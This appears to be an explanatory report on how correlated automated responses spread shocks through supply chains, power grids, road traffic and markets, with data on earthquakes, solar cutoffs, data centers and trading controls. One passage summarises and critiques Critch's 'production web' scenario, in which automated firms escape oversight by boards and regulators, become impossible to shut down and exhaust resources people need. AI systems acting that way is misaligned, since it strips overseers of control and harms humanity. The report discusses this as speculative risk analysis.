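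In the year after the earthquake, sales growth was 3.3 percentage points lower in the disaster area than elsewhere. The disaster reduced sales growth by 3.8 points among firms with a supplier in the area, so buying from a damaged firm was about as harmful on average as being in the damaged area. Among the customers of those buyers, it reduced growth by 2.8 points. Damaged firms also bought less, which reduced growth by 3.1 points among their suppliers and 2.1 points among their suppliers' suppliers.

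The four prefectures hit hardest by Japan's 2011 earthquake produced only 4.6 percent of the country's output, and their own slowdown could explain a fall of about 0.1 percentage points in national growth. Using an economic model fitted to the data, Carvalho and colleagues estimate that the disaster reduced growth by 0.47 points. Without trade between the disaster area and the rest of the country, the reduction would have been 0.21 points, so supply links more than doubled it.

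Japan's big carmakers escaped serious damage, but a shortage of microcontrollers, the small chips that run a car's electronics, held back their recovery, according to Tuck School of Business' *Operations’ Intricate Science*. A new vehicle contains about 100 microcontrollers.

Supply links may not account for the whole slump in output. Several power plants also shut down, and the government ordered large users in two regions to cut their electricity use by 15 percent that summer. Schnell and Weinstein attribute the long fall in industrial production to the loss of energy. Carvalho and colleagues cite this research and present their own explanation as complementary. National industrial production fell by 13.4 percent in April 2011 but returned to its earlier growth rate within a year.

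### How much output depends on a single firm

An earthquake hits thousands of firms at once, so researchers can't learn from it what would happen if just one of them failed. In *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks*, Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2022) estimated this for each of 91,595 Hungarian firms. They mapped the firms' suppliers and customers using 2017 value-added tax records of sales between companies.

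They then removed one firm at a time in a simulation. Its customers lose an input. If a manufacturer loses a physical input, such as a tire maker's rubber, its output falls to what the scarcest input allows. If it loses a service, such as consulting, its output falls only in part. The removed firm's suppliers lose a customer and cut production as well. The simulation passes these cuts from firm to firm until they become negligible, and then adds up the damage:

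risk index of the removed firm = sum over all firms of (share of total sales × share of output lost)

For 32 firms, the index was about 23 percent, meaning that the failure of any one of them would affect nearly a quarter of the network's output. Only 165 firms had an index above 1 percent, and the typical firm's was close to zero.

Size was a poor guide to which firms belonged to the top group. About two thirds of the 32 firms formed a core so interdependent that if one stopped, the rest would too. The others supplied that core, and some were small. A workshop that makes the only suitable valve for a large chemical plant can therefore have the same index as the plant. It would lose that rank if it sold to a less important customer instead, or if the plant found a second source. Of the 32 firms in the group in 2016, 12 had left by 2017.

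The 23 percent figure is probably too high as a forecast. In the simulation, manufacturers hold no stock of inputs, and the steps do not correspond to days or weeks, so the index is the same whether a stoppage lasts an afternoon or a year. On the other hand, the data leave out foreign suppliers, on which a small, open economy depends heavily. Diem and colleagues also had to guess from each firm's industry which inputs were essential. Researchers have checked the result in few other countries, because data on individual supply links exist in only "a very few countries" (Reisch, Heiler and colleagues, 2022, *Monitoring supply networks from mobile phone data for estimating the systemic risk*).

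### Suppliers that share a hidden source

Companies usually protect themselves against losing a supplier by buying from two. This works poorly if both suppliers depend on the same plant further upstream, and buyers often can't tell whether they do. In a 2021 preprint of their study, Diem and colleagues noted that most companies manage their direct suppliers but do not know whom those suppliers rely on.

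A second source helps much less if it tends to fail at the same time as the first, as with the grid forecaster and its backup. Suppose two canneries each fail to deliver in 10 percent of months. A grocer that buys from both would get nothing in 1 percent of months if the failures were independent, but in about 8 percent if both canneries buy their tins from the same factory and it stops in 8 percent of months.

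A grocer that suspects two suppliers share a source may decide not to sign a contract with the second. *Risk Propagation in Endogenous Supply Chains* (Titton, 2024) models this choice, assuming that each firm can produce as long as at least one of its suppliers delivers. Firms know the general level of risk but can't observe their suppliers' own sources. If they expect suppliers to fail together, the added reliability from another supplier is worth less to them than the contract costs, so they sign fewer contracts than would be best for the whole chain. They also ignore the benefit to their customers, who would have been willing to pay for a more reliable supply. In the model, a tiny rise in the correlation of risks at the start of the chain can cause a large loss further down.

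Titton's real-world example is Hurricane Laura, which struck a petrochemical district in Louisiana and Texas in August 2020. Polymer plants there stopped work, and up to 15 percent of US producers of two common plastics could not get the inputs they needed.

In Titton's model, better information makes large failures more likely. When firms know exactly how risky each source is, every firm reduces its own risk, but the chain as a whole becomes as fragile as possible. This is probably because all the firms pick the same safest sources and then fail together if one of those sources stops. The result is stylized, but it matters for purchasing software because a program that ranks suppliers by reliability could send many buyers to one factory, much as the simulated freight agents crowded onto one carrier.

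### When thin stocks are safer than they look

Software that forecasts better can often also respond faster. Suppose the store with 16 tins of safety stock has a program that detects the surge early and gets 20 more tins from another warehouse in time. That store ends the bad week about 4 tins short, while a store with 33 tins and no such program ends it 7 short. A good enough model could also predict events that used to count as shocks, such as a strike announced in the local press.

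Some evidence supports this reply. In an early version of the Japanese study, Carvalho and colleagues found that firms with trading partners in the disaster area tended to start dealing with new partners. The Hungarian simulation lets customers partly replace a failed supplier if its market share is small. Without that option, the top group grew from 32 firms to 743, each of which could affect about 30 percent of output. Firms also change suppliers routinely. About 55 percent of supply links disappear within a year, according to research cited in *Systemic risk mitigation in supply chains through network rewiring* (Zelbi, Ialongo and Thurner, 2026).

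Zelbi and colleagues tested how much deliberately chosen supplier changes could reduce risk. In six networks of about 1,000 firms each from Ecuador and Hungary, including food and soft drink producers, they swapped firms' suppliers of the same kind of product. Swaps chosen to lower the average risk index cut it by 16 to 50 percent without reducing output. Random swaps barely changed it, so ordinary supplier turnover probably doesn't make a network safer by itself. The researchers did not consider what the swaps would cost or why firms would agree to them.

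Rerouting works best when few firms need it. If 100 stores each want 20 extra tins and the other warehouse has only 500 to spare, each gets five and ends the week about 19 short. The store with 33 tins of safety stock is better off even if it gets none of the extra supply. Faster software could change which stores get the spare tins, but there won't be more tins until the cannery makes them. Thin stocks with good rerouting therefore protect reasonably well against a fire at one plant, but poorly against a drought or a pandemic.

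### Catastrophe and the "production web"

The losses researchers have measured so far fall well short of catastrophe. Japan lost about half a percentage point of growth for a year. But growth figures can understate harm to people. A pharmacy's weekly insulin delivery adds almost nothing to national output, yet patients could die without it. A long shortage of food, medicine or power would be far more dangerous than these goods' share of the economy suggests.

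Some AI researchers worry about a different and much more speculative outcome, in which automated firms produce plenty but stop serving people. Andrew Critch calls this the "production web" in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In Critch's story, companies adopt software that can do most of their management. Those that hold back lose business, so nearly all automate. Firms in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another, faster than any person can follow, until together they can operate without outside input.

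At first people benefit, because goods are plentiful and cheap. This also makes it hard to build a legal case against the companies, since competition law focuses on harm to consumers. Regulators lose track of what the companies are doing, and board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely keep them content. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

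Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another, the banks automate as well. All of them end the same way because competitive pressure drives the process, whichever company or program takes each step. Fixing or switching off a single system would therefore not stop it.

The production web is very different from a shortage. After the earthquake, Japanese firms wanted to supply their customers but could not, and output recovered as they made repairs and found other suppliers. In the production web, output keeps rising and nothing is broken. Evidence that shortages spread between firms is therefore not evidence that a production web could form.

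Critics argue that the story assumes what it needs to prove. Critch writes that the companies' real objectives lie in opaque networks of parameters left over from early training. If so, each company's software is already failing to do what its owners want, a familiar problem that can arise with a single AI system. Software that did serve its owners would warn them of the danger and work as hard to secure drinking water as steel. The owners would also still receive the profits and could spend them on what people need.

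Defenders can answer that owners might give up control themselves. A board that meets its automated manager every week slows its company down, so it tells the manager to act first and report later. Other boards do the same, though they would all prefer a slower pace. Each automated manager follows its instructions, but the boards still lose track of what their companies do.

That answer makes the loss of oversight plausible, but it explains the extinction less well. Looking after people may take only a small part of an automated economy's output, in which case competition would put little pressure on firms to stop. Governments also control land, permits and courts, and could act while the companies still depend on them. The early steps of the story deserve attention because they resemble ordinary competition, but the last steps have no real precedent. Much depends on whether boards that all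 want to slow down could agree to do so. Competition law might make that harder because it restricts agreements between rivals.

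## Synchronized responses in power grids and road networks

A power grid stores almost no energy, so its operators have only seconds to deal with a gap between supply and demand. Much of the equipment that reacts in those seconds belongs to customers, such as rooftop solar panels or backup batteries in a data center, and serves only its owner. One device barely affects the grid, but thousands that follow the same rule can have the same effect as the sudden failure of a large power station.

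### Why a grid has to balance from second to second

Conventional power stations contain heavy generators that spin in step. Their speed sets the grid's frequency, which is normally 50 hertz (cycles per second) in Europe and 60 in the United States. When customers draw more power than the stations supply, the difference comes out of the energy of the spinning machines, and they slow down. When there is too much power, they speed up. In simplified form:

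change in frequency per second = normal frequency × (supply − demand) ÷ (2 × energy in the spinning machines)

According to ENTSO-E's *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2014), a study by Europe's grid operators, demand on continental Europe's shared grid ranges from 220 to 440 gigawatts. If demand is at the low end and the grid's spinning machines store enough energy to meet it for four seconds, losing a one-gigawatt power station makes the frequency fall by about 0.03 hertz per second, which gives reserves time to respond. Losing nine gigawatts under the same conditions makes it fall by about 0.26 hertz per second. Without a response from reserves, within about four seconds it would reach 49 hertz, the level at which the grid starts to cut off customers automatically.

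Together, 900,000 rooftop solar systems of 10 kilowatts each produce 9,000 megawatts. If each system is out of order 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, the lost output will almost always be between 87 and 93 megawatts. An operator can easily plan for that. If all the systems obey the same instruction to switch off, the operator loses all 9,000 megawatts at once.

### Germany's 50.2 hertz problem

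Germany's technical rules included such an instruction from 2005 and 2006, when small generators on the low-voltage network were first required to switch off immediately if the frequency rose to 50.2 hertz, according to Döring, who worked at the consultancy Ecofys. The rule made sense locally because a frequency limit helps a solar system detect that its part of the network has lost its connection to the main grid, so that it doesn't keep the wires live and endanger people. Germany also had very little solar power at the time.

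*Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from Germany's economics ministry (BMWi), cites an Ecofys study which found that solar systems producing about nine gigawatts could shut down at the same moment. The reserves of the whole continental grid could cover a loss of three gigawatts.

The cutoff would have removed far more power than the surplus that triggered it. Suppose a surplus of two gigawatts pushes the frequency up to 50.2 hertz, and nine gigawatts of solar power switch off. The grid is now seven gigawatts short. By the formula above, the frequency falls by 0.2 hertz per second and reaches 49 hertz in about six seconds if reserves don't respond. At 49.5 hertz, a second group of small plants, including wind farms and biomass plants, would also have switched off. The ministry put their capacity at 27 gigawatts.

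ENTSO-E's simulations suggested that when small generators were producing a lot of power, cutting off a first group of customers would not have stopped the collapse. The danger was greatest when demand was low and the sun and wind were strong, because fewer heavy generators were running to slow the fall in frequency.

Engineers found the fault before it caused a blackout, but correcting it took years. An ordinance of July 2012 gave grid companies three years to change the settings of existing solar systems larger than 10 kilowatts. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011) had estimated the cost at 65 to 175 million euros. By August 2014 the grid companies had changed about 200,000 systems, according to pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014), which attributed delays to the number of network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers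 involved. Solar systems now reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises, according to Clean Energy Wire.

ENTSO-E expected about 8,200 megawatts of capacity across the continent to keep the 50.2 hertz setting even after the German and Italian programs were complete. It considered about 6,000 megawatts the most the grid could tolerate.

The cause was a single number in a technical rule, with no AI or optimization involved. Buying from several manufacturers gave no protection because they all built to the same rule. The same could happen with chargers or batteries whose makers all copy one default setting.

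### Data centers that leave the grid together

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor, which protects against surges, failed on a high-voltage line in Virginia, and the grid then lost demand rather than supply. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the US grid, reconstructed the event in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

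The line's automatic equipment switched it off and then tried to reconnect it three times from each end. This produced six short circuits in 82 seconds, each lasting less than a tenth of a second. During each one, the voltage nearby fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

Data centers have batteries or flywheels that take over when the voltage drops. Many return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers, but some also have a control that counts disturbances. Typically, three within a minute make the site switch to backup power and stay there until someone reconnects it by hand. In one incident, the third voltage dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours. In total, the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, all from data centers.

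The immediate effects were mild. The frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz, and operators had to lower the voltage, which had risen to 7 percent above normal. The size of the loss still worried NERC. Operators had long planned for power stations to fail suddenly, but a fault had never before removed so much demand at once.

Both automatic systems worked as intended. The line's system tried to restore service and the data centers' systems protected their servers, but the counters registered the repeated reconnection attempts as signs of an unreliable grid. With the typical settings, longer waits would have kept most of the data centers connected, because rounds of attempts more than a minute apart would have caused no more than two dips in any single minute. However, the line would have taken longer to return to service after a temporary fault.

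A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of a dozen other states, reported that a mechanical failure took a line out of service at 7:56 a.m. Data centers using 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power, which disturbed the voltage and caused a second group using 1,099 megawatts to leave the grid. PJM put the total at about 3,800 megawatts, nearly 4 percent of all demand on its system, and needed nine minutes to bring supply and demand back within its limits. In the 2024 event, data centers had left because of repeated disturbances from the line itself, not because other data centers had left.

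Neither report blames AI. Some of the sites may have been training or running AI models, but the controls described in 2024 were simple counters and voltage limits. AI matters here mainly because it is increasing the number of data centers. PJM already serves about 10 gigawatts of large computing sites and expects to add as many as 30 more gigawatts by 2030 (PJM, 2026).

### What US regulators have required since 2024

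For two years the response was mostly voluntary. In May 2026, NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) warned that grid companies generally lacked adequate methods for handling data centers. It called on them to take seven steps, such as collecting each site's protection settings and studying how much demand a single fault could remove. The companies had to report their progress by 3 August but faced no penalty for not taking the steps.

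On 16 July, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit mandatory standards by the end of the year. Its order, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), cites several disturbances that computing sites had caused or worsened. The drafts NERC (2026) published in August cover connection studies, operating data, communications, the coordination of protection equipment and the recording of disturbances. They passed a final ballot in October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

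The first NERC standards leave out the most direct remedy, a duty to stay connected through a brief disturbance. PJM expects NERC to add this duty in 2027. Its own proposal would impose one from 16 January 2027 and give existing sites at least a year to comply. PJM says the rule would have reduced the effects of the July event if data centers had followed it.

Both proposals apply to sites of 50 megawatts or more. NERC's May draft of its criteria for registering data centers had set the threshold at 20 megawatts. Like the EU's test for critical companies, the 50-megawatt threshold applies to each site separately. Forty sites of 40 megawatts with the same counter could therefore together remove more demand than the grid lost in 2024, and none of them would have to comply.

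### How the cheapest hour becomes a new peak

Batteries, car chargers and heating systems can also synchronize when nothing has failed, because low electricity prices prompt them all to draw power at the same time. Suppose a town uses 12 megawatts at its evening peak and 4 megawatts at 2 a.m. It has 2,000 electric cars, each of which needs three hours of charging at 7 kilowatts. If they all charge during the three cheapest hours, which start at 2 a.m., they add 14 megawatts and raise demand to 18, which is 50 percent above the evening peak. The same charging would add only 4.2 megawatts if it were spread evenly over ten hours of the night.

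Each charger, like the cold stores that all move their cooling to 2 a.m., responded correctly to the prices it received. A fixed night tariff makes the peak worse because the price stays low no matter how many cars start charging.

Powell, Cezar and colleagues studied the effect on a much larger scale in *Charging infrastructure access and operation to reduce the grid impacts of deep electric vehicle adoption* (2022), which simulated the power grid of the western United States in 2035. Electric cars raised peak net demand (demand minus wind and solar power) by up to 25 percent, depending on where and how people charged. Controls that optimized charging for local goals could strain the wider grid, and uncoordinated daytime charging could serve it better because solar power is plentiful then. The study modeled ordinary charging controls, without AI agents, and the 25 percent reflects the larger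 number of electric cars as well as when they charge.

In Britain, *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require home and workplace chargers to wait a random time of up to 600 seconds by default before they act. This limit must be remotely adjustable, up to 1,800 seconds. The government's stated reason was grid stability, according to CMS's *The future is smart*. The regulations define peak hours as 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. on weekdays. Without a random delay, many chargers set to avoid the peak could start together at 10 p.m., causing a sudden jump in demand.

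For 100,000 chargers of 7 kilowatts each, the delay turns an instant jump of 700 megawatts into a rise of about 70 megawatts a minute, which power stations can follow far more easily. A delay of up to 30 minutes would reduce the rise to about 23 megawatts a minute. But once the delay is over, all the cars are charging and demand is still 700 megawatts higher, so the rule slows the rise without lowering the peak.

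Chargers that provide demand response are exempt from the ten-minute delay, according to the charger maker myenergi's *Smart charge point regulations explained*. A delay would be unhelpful when the grid needs them to pause immediately. The company that controls the chargers can stagger its commands, but a faulty command could reach every charger in the same second.

### Braess's paradox and a shortcut that slows everyone

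Drivers who all look for the fastest route can create a similar problem on the roads. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that adding a road can make every trip longer. In a standard example, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End through either A or B. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow one that takes *T*/100 minutes, where *T* is the number of cars on it.

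- Start to A is narrow, and A to End is wide.
- Start to B is wide, and B to End is narrow.

The drivers split evenly, 2,000 on each route, and every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

Now the city opens a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. The first driver to use it takes both narrow roads and arrives in about 40 minutes. Others follow, because even with all 4,000 cars on it, a narrow road takes 40 minutes, less than the 45 minutes on a wide one. Everyone therefore takes both narrow roads, and every trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Going back to an old route would take a driver 85 minutes, so nobody does.

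The paradox depends on the amount of traffic. In this network, the link shortens trips if there are fewer than 3,000 drivers, lengthens them if there are between 3,000 and 9,000, and goes unused if there are more than 9,000.

The shortcut's effect also depends on how many drivers know about it. Suppose only drivers with a routing app use the shortcut, while the rest split evenly between the old routes.

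| Drivers with the app | Trip with the app | Trip without it | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65 min | 65 min |
| 1,000 | 50 min | 70 min | 65 min |
| 2,000 | 60 min | 75 min | 67.5 min |
| 3,000 | 70 min | 80 min | 72.5 min |
| 4,000 | 80 min | – | 80 min |

With 1,000 users, the app does no harm on average, although other drivers lose five minutes each. As more drivers adopt it, using the app remains faster than not using it, so adoption continues until everyone is worse off than before. A test on a few hundred drivers would miss this harm and make the app look excellent.

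This follows from arithmetic and doesn't require AI or any other software. Real cities may contain such roads. In *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (2008), Youn, Gastner and Jeong modeled traffic in Boston, New York and London and found a few streets whose closure would shorten the average trip.

### What routing apps do to real traffic

Real networks have many more routes than Braess's example, and most evidence suggests that routing apps save their users time. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Cabannes and colleagues, 2021) reports a simulation of traffic in Salt Lake City in which Google Maps users saved 6.5 percent of their travel time on average and cut their carbon dioxide emissions by 1.7 percent. Users whom the app directed away from their usual route saved 12.5 percent of their travel time. This case involves AI because Google uses neural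 networks to predict travel times.

Several of the researchers worked for Google, and the study used traffic data from the COVID-19 pandemic, when roads were emptier. The researchers expected larger savings as congestion returned. That is plausible because heavier traffic creates more delays to avoid, but it also makes one driver's detour more likely to slow others down. The averages cover the app's users and don't show how people on the side streets were affected.

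In *Negative externalities of GPS-enabled routing applications* (2016), Thai, Laurent-Brouty and Bayen studied the effects of routing apps using a mathematical model of traffic that did not involve AI. As more drivers used the apps, average travel times and total distance driven both fell. But more cars left the highway and cut through the towns beside it, bringing residents more noise and traffic.

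In January 2018, Leonia, a small New Jersey town near a busy bridge to New York, closed most of its side streets to non-residents during rush hours in response to such traffic. A town can do this because its residents can see the cars, but households near an overloaded transformer cannot see their neighbors' chargers.

Navigation apps can also send drivers down a road without accounting for why it is empty. During the December 2017 wildfires around Los Angeles, the Los Angeles Times reported that police asked drivers to avoid navigation apps because they were sending people toward clear streets in neighborhoods that were on fire. All users of the same app were missing the same information, so the failure had a common cause and had little to do with Braess's paradox.

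On balance, the evidence supports using routing apps on ordinary days. Road networks also have some protection that power grids lack, because a jam builds over minutes and the app can send later drivers elsewhere. The data centers in Virginia, by contrast, disconnected from the grid faster than any operator could respond.

### Learning agents in power systems

Software that learns from experience might avoid a crowded hour, but only if its copies don't all react in the same way at once. Suppose 2,000 chargers can use power at either 2 or 3 a.m., and each picks the hour that was cheaper the night before. If they all choose 2 a.m. on the first night, they drive up its price, so they all choose 3 a.m. on the second. They keep switching every night, although each one acts on correct data. If only a tenth of the chargers in the more expensive hour switch each night, the chargers are split almost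 evenly after about a week. After that, only about 100 switch per night.

Most research on learning agents in grid control covers a different arrangement, in which one operator controls the grid. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), built with the help of grid operators, is a set of simulated reinforcement learning tasks in which a program has to keep a grid running by changing how its lines connect or how much its power stations produce. Standard learning methods struggled with the grid's physical limits and with decisions that have long-delayed effects, and the researchers concluded that real grids need new methods.

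*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) uses agents built on language models to correct problems such as overloaded lines. One agent plans a series of changes, and another tests the plan in a simulation and can reverse it, which is a sensible precaution. Modern AI is central to both studies, but both took place in simulation, and neither involved programs belonging to competing firms.

Darius and colleagues describe a chain of trading programs in which each buys because the others have bought. This chain is still hypothetical. In an electricity market, a check like *Grid-Agent*'s would have difficulty detecting it, because each battery owner's simulation would hold the other batteries' behavior fixed. A thousand agents running the same check on the same forecast could therefore all approve the same plan.

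## Limits, delays and data sharing that reduce the risk

When a thousand battery owners each test a plan alone, they can miss the combined effect of their plans, so safeguards that don't depend on predicting that effect are useful. A firm can cap what its program may do, slow the program's reactions, share data with suppliers or keep more in reserve. Financial regulators have the most experience with caps, mainly on conventional trading software.

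### Caps that stop an order before it leaves the firm

The US market access rule requires brokers to check every order before it reaches an exchange and block any that exceed preset credit or capital limits or look like mistakes. With narrow exceptions, a broker must control those limits itself and not rely on a customer's assurances. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which adopted the rule, describes a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it places orders worth $720 million.

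The SEC (2025) estimated that complying with its market access rule costs 500 brokers about $46 million a year in total, or roughly $92,000 each. Preventing one loss the size of Knight Capital's every ten years would cover that cost. But the rule protects only firms that apply it properly. Brokers had to comply by July 2011, and Knight failed a year later with a limit it had never connected to its router.

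EU rules for trading algorithms add testing and an off switch. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* (2016), a firm must test a new algorithm away from the live market and then introduce it with preset limits on its orders. Once a year, the firm must show that its systems can handle twice the highest volume of the past six months. It must also be able to cancel all its unfilled orders at once, which the regulation calls "kill functionality". Another control counts a strategy's repetitions and, at a set number, disables it until a staff member turns it back on. Knight's old Power Peg function kept running because it had no working counter of this kind.

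A kill switch cannot reverse completed trades. The regulation also requires firms to test that an algorithm doesn't contribute to disorderly trading, but they have to test it without their rivals' programs, so the 9 percent selling rule of 2010 might still pass.

Caps also fail when people can click past them. On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion, according to the FCA, a British financial regulator. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a selling algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares. The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* describes a pop-up window with 711 alerts, only 18 of which were visible at a time. Most were warnings that the trader could override without reading them all. Citigroup had no cap on an order's total value that traders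 couldn't override.

After that day's crash in Nordic share prices, the EU's markets regulator reviewed such controls across the bloc. ESMA (2026) reported that most firms had them but that their practices were "not always robust". Its non-binding guidance treats hard blocks as mandatory, both for a whole order and for the pieces an algorithm splits it into. ESMA adds that many small rounds of retraining an AI can together produce a program that nobody has tested. It also notes that the AI Act doesn't currently class AI trading as high-risk, so the protection comes mostly from financial law.

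### How trading halts caused trouble on 24 August 2015

Price bands apply to the whole market instead of one firm. *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017) describes the US version, which the exchanges designed after the Flash Crash. Nobody may trade a share at a price too far from its average over the previous five minutes. If quotes stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the share's home exchange declares a five-minute pause on all exchanges and then reopens trading with an auction. Moise and Flaherty used canceled trades as a rough measure of erroneous ones and found no reduction compared with the simpler pauses that the bands replaced. Pauses became less common for large, heavily traded shares and more common for the rest.

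On 24 August 2015, fear about China's economy set off heavy selling as US markets opened. Volatile prices triggered 1,278 trading halts that day, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016). Most exchange-traded products are funds whose shares trade on an exchange at a price that should follow the value of their holdings. Four fifths of exchange-traded products had no halts, but trading in one fund was halted 11 times.

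The New York Stock Exchange, which relies partly on people to open trading on volatile days, had opened trading in only 38 percent of its S&P 500 stocks after five minutes. The rest were trading elsewhere, but the missing prices made it harder to work out what a fund was worth. The number of fund shares on offer near the current price was more than 90 percent below normal.

The late openings probably disabled another safeguard, the market-wide breaker that pauses all US share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reprints part of the SEC's report, explains that the official index used Friday's closing prices for shares that had not yet opened on their home exchange. The index fell only 5.2 percent and did not trigger the breaker, while the holdings of a fund that tracks it fell 8 percent at current prices.

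Restarting trading was also a problem. ICI, the fund industry's trade body, argued that the halts worked but that the exchanges had not coordinated their rules for reopening. One exchange limited how far a reopening price could be from the last price before the pause, so a fund whose price had fallen far below its proper value could not return to it in one step.

The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) compares three funds that track the S&P 500. Trading in one was halted twice, and between the halts the gap between its best buying and selling prices grew to more than 250 times the average. For the other two, the gap was about six times wider than normal, and their prices stayed close to those of S&P 500 futures.

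The comparison doesn't prove that the halts did the damage, because traders may have deserted the first fund before it stopped trading. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the pauses to a surge in trading combined with a withdrawal of willing buyers and sellers, so the halts were at least partly a result of trouble already under way.

The exchanges later fixed several faults. When a fund opened without a trade, the system had centered its first price band on the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer. For a fund worth $40 with a best bid of $10 and a best offer of $42, the band was centered on $26, so a trade at $40 would have been out of bounds. The exchanges changed this in July 2016, and the NYSE's *ETF Fact Sheet Amendment 12* reports about 75 percent fewer unnecessary pauses since then. The Federal Register's *Joint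 Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017) also requires trading in a paused security to wait until its home exchange reopens it, unless that exchange has a technical failure.

### What a cap on purchase orders would look like

A store that normally orders 50 cartons of milk a day could block any order above 150. That would stop a mistaken order for 150,000, but not a program stuck in a loop that orders 50 cartons a thousand times. The store also needs a limit on the running total, such as 500 cartons a week. Both limits should be enforced outside the program that places the orders, like a budget cap on an AI agent.

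Food orders also need a lower limit, because blocking a milk order empties a shelf, while blocking a share order usually does little harm. An order for zero cartons of something that sells every day should raise an alarm, and a blocked program should repeat last week's order instead of sending nothing.

The store's owner can set these limits, or a software vendor can build them in. A vendor's default would reach many small firms cheaply, but if every store kept it, they would all hit the cap at the same time in a genuine surge. German solar systems had a similar problem because they all used the same 50.2 hertz setting. Stores would be less likely to hit their caps together if each calculated its cap from its own sales.

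No single broker or exchange handles all orders between supermarkets and dairies, so a regulator has no one place to check food orders. Suppliers come closest to providing that check, because a dairy can hold an unusual order until a person at the supermarket chain confirms it. However, the dairy can't see the orders that the chain placed elsewhere.

A supplier can also remove the motive for inflated orders. In the earlier rationing example, two chains each need 100 cartons and the dairy has 150. If the dairy divides the milk according to last month's purchases, and those were equal, each chain gets 75 cartons however many it orders. This method is unfair to a growing chain, and it encourages chains to buy too much in normal months to secure a larger share later. A fee for canceled orders would discourage duplicate orders without encouraging overbuying, but a supplier with strong competitors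 may be unable to charge one.

### Closing only part of the gap

Caps stop extreme orders. A slower ordering rule makes everyday orders steadier, as the random delays in British car chargers do for the grid. An order-up-to policy closes the whole gap between stock and target each period. A variant that *Deepbullwhip* (2026) calls the proportional order-up-to policy closes only a fraction of it, 1/*T*:

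order = forecast + (target − stock on hand − stock on order) ÷ T

Suppose the forecast and target stay constant. The order then works out as an average of the last order and the latest sales:

new order = (1 − 1/T) × last order + (1/T) × latest sales

With *T* = 4, three quarters of each order comes from the last order. If a store that usually sells 100 cartons a day sells 110 one day, it orders 102.5 that night, then about 101.9 and 101.4 on the next two nights, and gradually replaces all ten extra cartons. Under the ordinary policy with a fixed target, it would order all ten extra cartons on the first night.

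If sales on different days are independent, the latest sales tell us nothing about the last order, so the variances of the two terms add up. In the long run the variance of orders, *V*, stays the same from day to day. With σ² as the variance of sales,

V = (1 − 1/T)² × V + σ²/T², which gives V = σ² ÷ (2T − 1)

At *T* = 4, orders vary one seventh as much as sales. The price is more variable stock, because the store waits longer to replace what it sold. For a lead time of *L* days,

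variance of stock = σ² × (L + (T − 1)² ÷ (2T − 1))

For a store whose daily sales have a standard deviation of 10 cartons, with a lead time of two days and enough safety stock to cover demand on 95 percent of days:

| T | Variance of orders ÷ variance of sales | Standard deviation of stock | Safety stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary policy) | 1 | 14.1 cartons | 23 cartons |
| 2 | 1/3 | 15.3 | 25 |
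| 4 | 1/7 | 18.1 | 30 |
| 8 | 1/15 | 22.9 | 38 |

The first step, adding two cartons of safety stock, removes two thirds of the variance. Later steps cost more and achieve less.

A slow rule also responds slowly to real changes. If sales rise permanently by 10 cartons a day and nobody updates the forecast, a store with *T* = 4 ends up holding 30 cartons fewer than it would under the ordinary policy, a shortfall equal to its entire safety stock. Updating the forecast fixes this but brings back some of the amplification. A firm could use a large *T* in normal weeks and a small one after a confirmed disruption, but if all its rivals switch at the same moment, their supplier still gets the surge.

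Smoothing orders can save the firm money despite the extra stock. *The myopic Order-Up-To policy with a proportional feedback controller* found that the saving can be substantial when larger orders cost more per unit, as they do for a factory that has to pay overtime. Factories therefore have a better reason to smooth their orders than shops do. At the printer company Lexmark, the variance of toner production orders fell from 5.4 times that of demand to 0.94 times under a new planning system, according to Polley and Weigel. Its stock also became steadier, which suggests that the old system was so poor that Lexmark could steady both orders and stock at once.

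Retail software can use the same ideas. Potter and Disney (2010), in *Removing bullwhip from the Tesco supply chain*, found seven replenishment algorithms in the supermarket's automated ordering system and applied research on the bullwhip effect to them. These methods don't require AI, but an AI agent's orders could pass through the same smoothing formula before reaching a supplier.

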